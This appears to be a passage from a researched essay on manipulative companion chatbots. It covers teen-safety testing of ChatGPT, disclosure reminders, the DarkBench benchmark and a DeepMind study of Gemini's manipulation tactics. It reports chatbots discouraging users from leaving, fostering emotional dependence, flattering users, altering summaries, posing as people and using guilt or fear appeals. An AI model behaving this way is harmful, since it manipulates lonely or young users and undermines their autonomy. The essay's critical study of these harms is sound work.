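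The rules are less clear about a lonely man who asks the chatbot for company every night and says it helps. Faithfulness to his intent, another of the five values, seems to favour talking to him, while concern for his agency may favour encouraging him to call his brother. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considered the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

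Training a model to follow such rules can change its behaviour considerably. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a retrained GPT-5 met the company's standard in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the earlier version. However, OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test.

The independent evidence on teenagers is less encouraging. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that the chatbot would not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings. Common Sense Media sent the same 168 prompts from a 13-year-old's and a 17-year-old's account before and after the launch. The chatbot refused romantic and sexual role-play both times, but most of its replies were effectively the same after the launch, including many in which it talked like a friend. When a tester mentioned that friends thought they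 talked to it too much, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" in both rounds.

ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when a tester described trouble with another person, such as an aggressive brother. It rarely did this when the possible problem was the user's relationship with ChatGPT. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that parents wouldn't be able to see how little had changed.

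The two rounds of testing were several weeks apart, so changes to the underlying model could have affected the comparison, and Common Sense Media didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. Still, the transcripts show that the chatbot gave replies its rules discourage. A ban on sexual role-play may be easier to enforce than a rule against being too friendly, because it is easier to specify and check.

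### Features around the conversation

OpenAI introduced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025 and promised them again for teenagers a year later. Common Sense Media's testers saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts on the teenage version. Both appeared in chats of more than 150 messages, which took about an hour and a half. None appeared in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread across several chats. A teenager who opens a new chat for each subject might therefore never see one. OpenAI could fix this by counting time across the whole app, but it would still have to test whether people who see a reminder stop.

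Firm limits worked better in the tests. Quiet Hours, a setting that lets parents block the app at chosen times, kept testers out unless they changed the device's time zone. Such a limit is reasonable for a thirteen-year-old but harder to justify for an adult. But an adult could set their own limit in advance, which would give some weight to the smoker's wish to quit.

Developers can also remove something useful when they make a chatbot less engaging. Psychiatrists had marked some prompts as needing crisis help. Before the teenage version of ChatGPT launched, nearly every reply to these prompts contained a question, but afterwards only 13% did. Many of the questions that disappeared had been safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint. The chatbot still invited users to carry on, telling a tester who described symptoms of psychosis, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing."

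Common Sense Media doesn't explain why the questions disappeared, and OpenAI may not have been trying to reduce engagement. But the result shows why a developer shouldn't penalise every follow-up question.

### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

Several laws require chatbots to tell users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. But most companion app users already know this, and Cheng and colleagues found that labelling advice as coming from an AI didn't make it less persuasive.

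Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study technology and health, go further in a February 2026 opinion paper, arguing that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. For a woman who turns to a chatbot because she has nobody to talk to, the notice might be a reminder of her isolation. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* adds that the risk probably depends on the subject, and that a reminder might do less harm in a less emotional conversation. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality, though one message can't show that a reminder would have strengthened such a wish.

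An experiment by Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, gives this argument limited support. They recruited 46 people at places such as fairs and a museum, and had each talk to a Replika companion named Jackie for fifteen minutes. Beforehand, half read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and half read that its social behaviour had no mind or emotion behind it. People who read the first description saw more potential for a bond with Jackie, but the two groups didn't clearly differ on whether Jackie could inspire or fulfil them.

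Banks and Li infer that repeated notices might deprive some people of support they value. But each participant read only one description, before the chat began, so nobody saw repeated notices. Only two participants regularly used an AI companion, and it isn't clear that the descriptions changed what people thought Jackie was. If repeated notices do weaken the sense of a bond, they could also help someone who is becoming dependent.

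A company could settle the question by randomly varying the wording and timing of its notices and following users for several months. It would need to analyse the results for isolated users separately, since an average across all users could hide harm to them.

### How to measure manipulation before release

The cheapest way to test a model is to send it many prompts and have language models grade the replies. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote example prompts designed to elicit six kinds of behaviour, then used language models to produce more, for a total of 660. They collected one reply to each prompt from each of 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Three of the 14 then judged whether each of the 9,240 replies, including their own, showed the behaviour its prompt targeted.

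| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| User retention | Trying to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Sycophancy | Even slight dishonesty that reinforces the user's views | 13% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% |
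| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% |
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when summarising or rewording it | 79% |

Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so the overall average of 48% doesn't mean that half of ordinary replies are manipulative. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models. On user retention, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41% and Llama 3 70B scored 97%.

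The overall score isn't a reliable basis for choosing between models. GPT-4o averaged 55% and Mixtral 8x7B 56%, but GPT-4o posed as a person in 33% of the relevant tests and Mixtral in 76%. A developer could also lower a model's average 10 points by reducing harmful generation from 80% to 20%, even if the model appealed to friendship as often as before.

The judges may have been biased too. Gemini, one of the three, rated its own family of models as less biased towards their maker than the other two judges did. The benchmark also tested models without the private system prompts that companies use in their products, so the developer of a companion app would have to run the benchmark's prompts on its finished characters to see how they perform.

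A benchmark of this kind can't show whether manipulation works on people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested this for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third then read cards arguing for one side, and the rest discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns.

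Gemini had secret instructions to argue for one side. In one group, the instructions told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other they gave it only the goal, and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment to support a campaign group. (The group was fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.)

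In the policy conversations, Gemini used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards did, but the extra manipulation didn't make Gemini clearly more persuasive on policy. Gemini was most effective on investments. On supplements, the version given only the goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

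People tended to change their opinions less when Gemini appealed to fear and guilt, and more when it tried to make them doubt their surroundings. Perhaps people resisted the guilt, as many did in the farewell experiment, or perhaps Gemini tried it mainly on people who were already resisting. A developer has to measure both how often a chatbot manipulates and what happens to people when it does, because reducing one doesn't guarantee reducing the other.

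The 8.8% is also not a rate for everyday use, because even that version had a hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues didn't test companionship or romance, where users might find guilt much harder to ignore.

### What short tests miss

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a test that is closer to ordinary use. Participants plan a trip or research a work presentation with a chatbot in conversations of 13 to 15 turns. Each conversation has five planned points where a dark pattern can appear, followed by a choice that shows whether the participant went along with it. A company that makes companion chatbots could use the same design by having a character plead with some users at the end of a chat and recording who stays.

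But fifteen turns are too few for a user to start missing a chatbot. In a long relationship, the chatbot accumulates memories, the user may start to feel responsible for it, and each late night makes the next day harder. A test on a new account can't capture these effects. It can also miss how safeguards perform in long conversations. ChatGPT's break reminders, for example, appeared only in chats of more than 150 messages.

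Developers could load a test account with months of realistic history, which is quick but relies on an invented user. To learn how a chatbot affects real people, they would need to randomly assign users to different versions and follow both groups for months. Suppose 2% of users become seriously dependent on one version and 2.5% on another. Developers would need about 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most academic trials recruit far fewer people, but an app with a million users could easily include that many.

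The trial would also expose some people to the worse version, so the company would need a rule for stopping early. It would also have to define dependence before seeing the results. OpenAI's rules for teenagers forbid encouraging emotional dependence, but the company does not name it among the areas its new under-18 evaluations cover, which include self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content.

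### Monitoring after release

A company can keep looking for harm once people are using the product. It could count users who say they want to cut down but don't, or whose chats increasingly run past midnight. Users lose some privacy this way, and they benefit only if the company responds well to what it finds.

ChatGPT's alerts to parents show how difficult that is. Common Sense Media's testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents, and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI told the testers that accounts had to be linked for about three hours before alerts would work, but some of the new accounts had been linked for longer. The study's only four alerts came from accounts that testers had used for weeks.

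Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on the severity of a single one. Four alerts are too few to confirm this, but if it is right, a parent who trusts the feature might not hear about a child's first crisis.

More alerts wouldn't always be better. One of the teenagers the testers invented lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could have put her in danger. Monitoring also can't protect teenagers if the chatbot treats them as adults. Testers spent a week on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, discussing puberty and middle school and sometimes giving their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched the accounts to the teenage version.

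### Changing or ending a companion

If monitoring reveals a problem, a developer can change the chatbot or withdraw it, but doing so suddenly can hurt the people most attached to it, as happened when Replika restricted erotic role-play in 2023. Knox and colleagues list vulnerability to a product's closure as a harmful trait of AI companions.

They also worry about the opposite problem, that a relationship with a chatbot has no natural end. One Replika user they quote knew that his companion was a program, but still wondered how to make sure she could go on without him, since she had told him she would be alone. Other users described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account.

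Knox and colleagues suggest that an app could give the companion a happy ending. They draw on the Tamagotchi, the digital pet of the 1990s. Children were distressed when a neglected one died, but some well-cared-for Tamagotchis found a partner and moved away. A companion character could similarly leave for a new life. The idea is untested with adults who have confided in a chatbot for years, and some might take the departure as a rejection.

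Giving notice is a simpler precaution. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 within about a month. It limited those users to two hours a day in the meantime and said it would lower the limit before the ban began. This gave teenagers some time to adjust, but no one has shown that gradual withdrawal causes less grief than sudden withdrawal. A company could find out by comparing different notice periods, while offering users a copy of their conversations and contact with a human counsellor.

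### Losing users to a less careful rival

Companies can object that if they make a chatbot less engaging, its users will move to a more engaging rival. Some evidence supports this. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot, and Chai's engagement training lengthened conversations and improved retention. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users missed the older model's manner that the company restored the model for paying customers within days.

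Even a small loss would matter to a subscription business. If a calmer character raised monthly cancellations from 8% to 9%, lifetime income per customer would fall by about a ninth.

But developers who hold back from maximising engagement don't always lose customers. In the farewell experiment, people became much more inclined to quit when the chatbot pleaded with them or tried to restrain them from leaving, so an app might keep more users by dropping both tactics. Chai's results also suggest this, since the reward that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. ChatGPT might have grown faster if OpenAI had kept the flattering update of April 2025, but its weekly audience still rose from 500 million to 800 million in the six months after OpenAI withdrew it.

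Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid lawsuits and scandal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. This reason is weaker for a small company whose app few people have heard of and which may have little money to pay damages.

The objection is strongest for the line "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people talking without making them more inclined to quit. A company that drops this line while its rivals keep it may lose some usage without retaining more customers. That is a good argument for a rule that binds every company, but it doesn't justify keeping the pleas that drive customers away or asking a teenager in crisis to help choose the next model.
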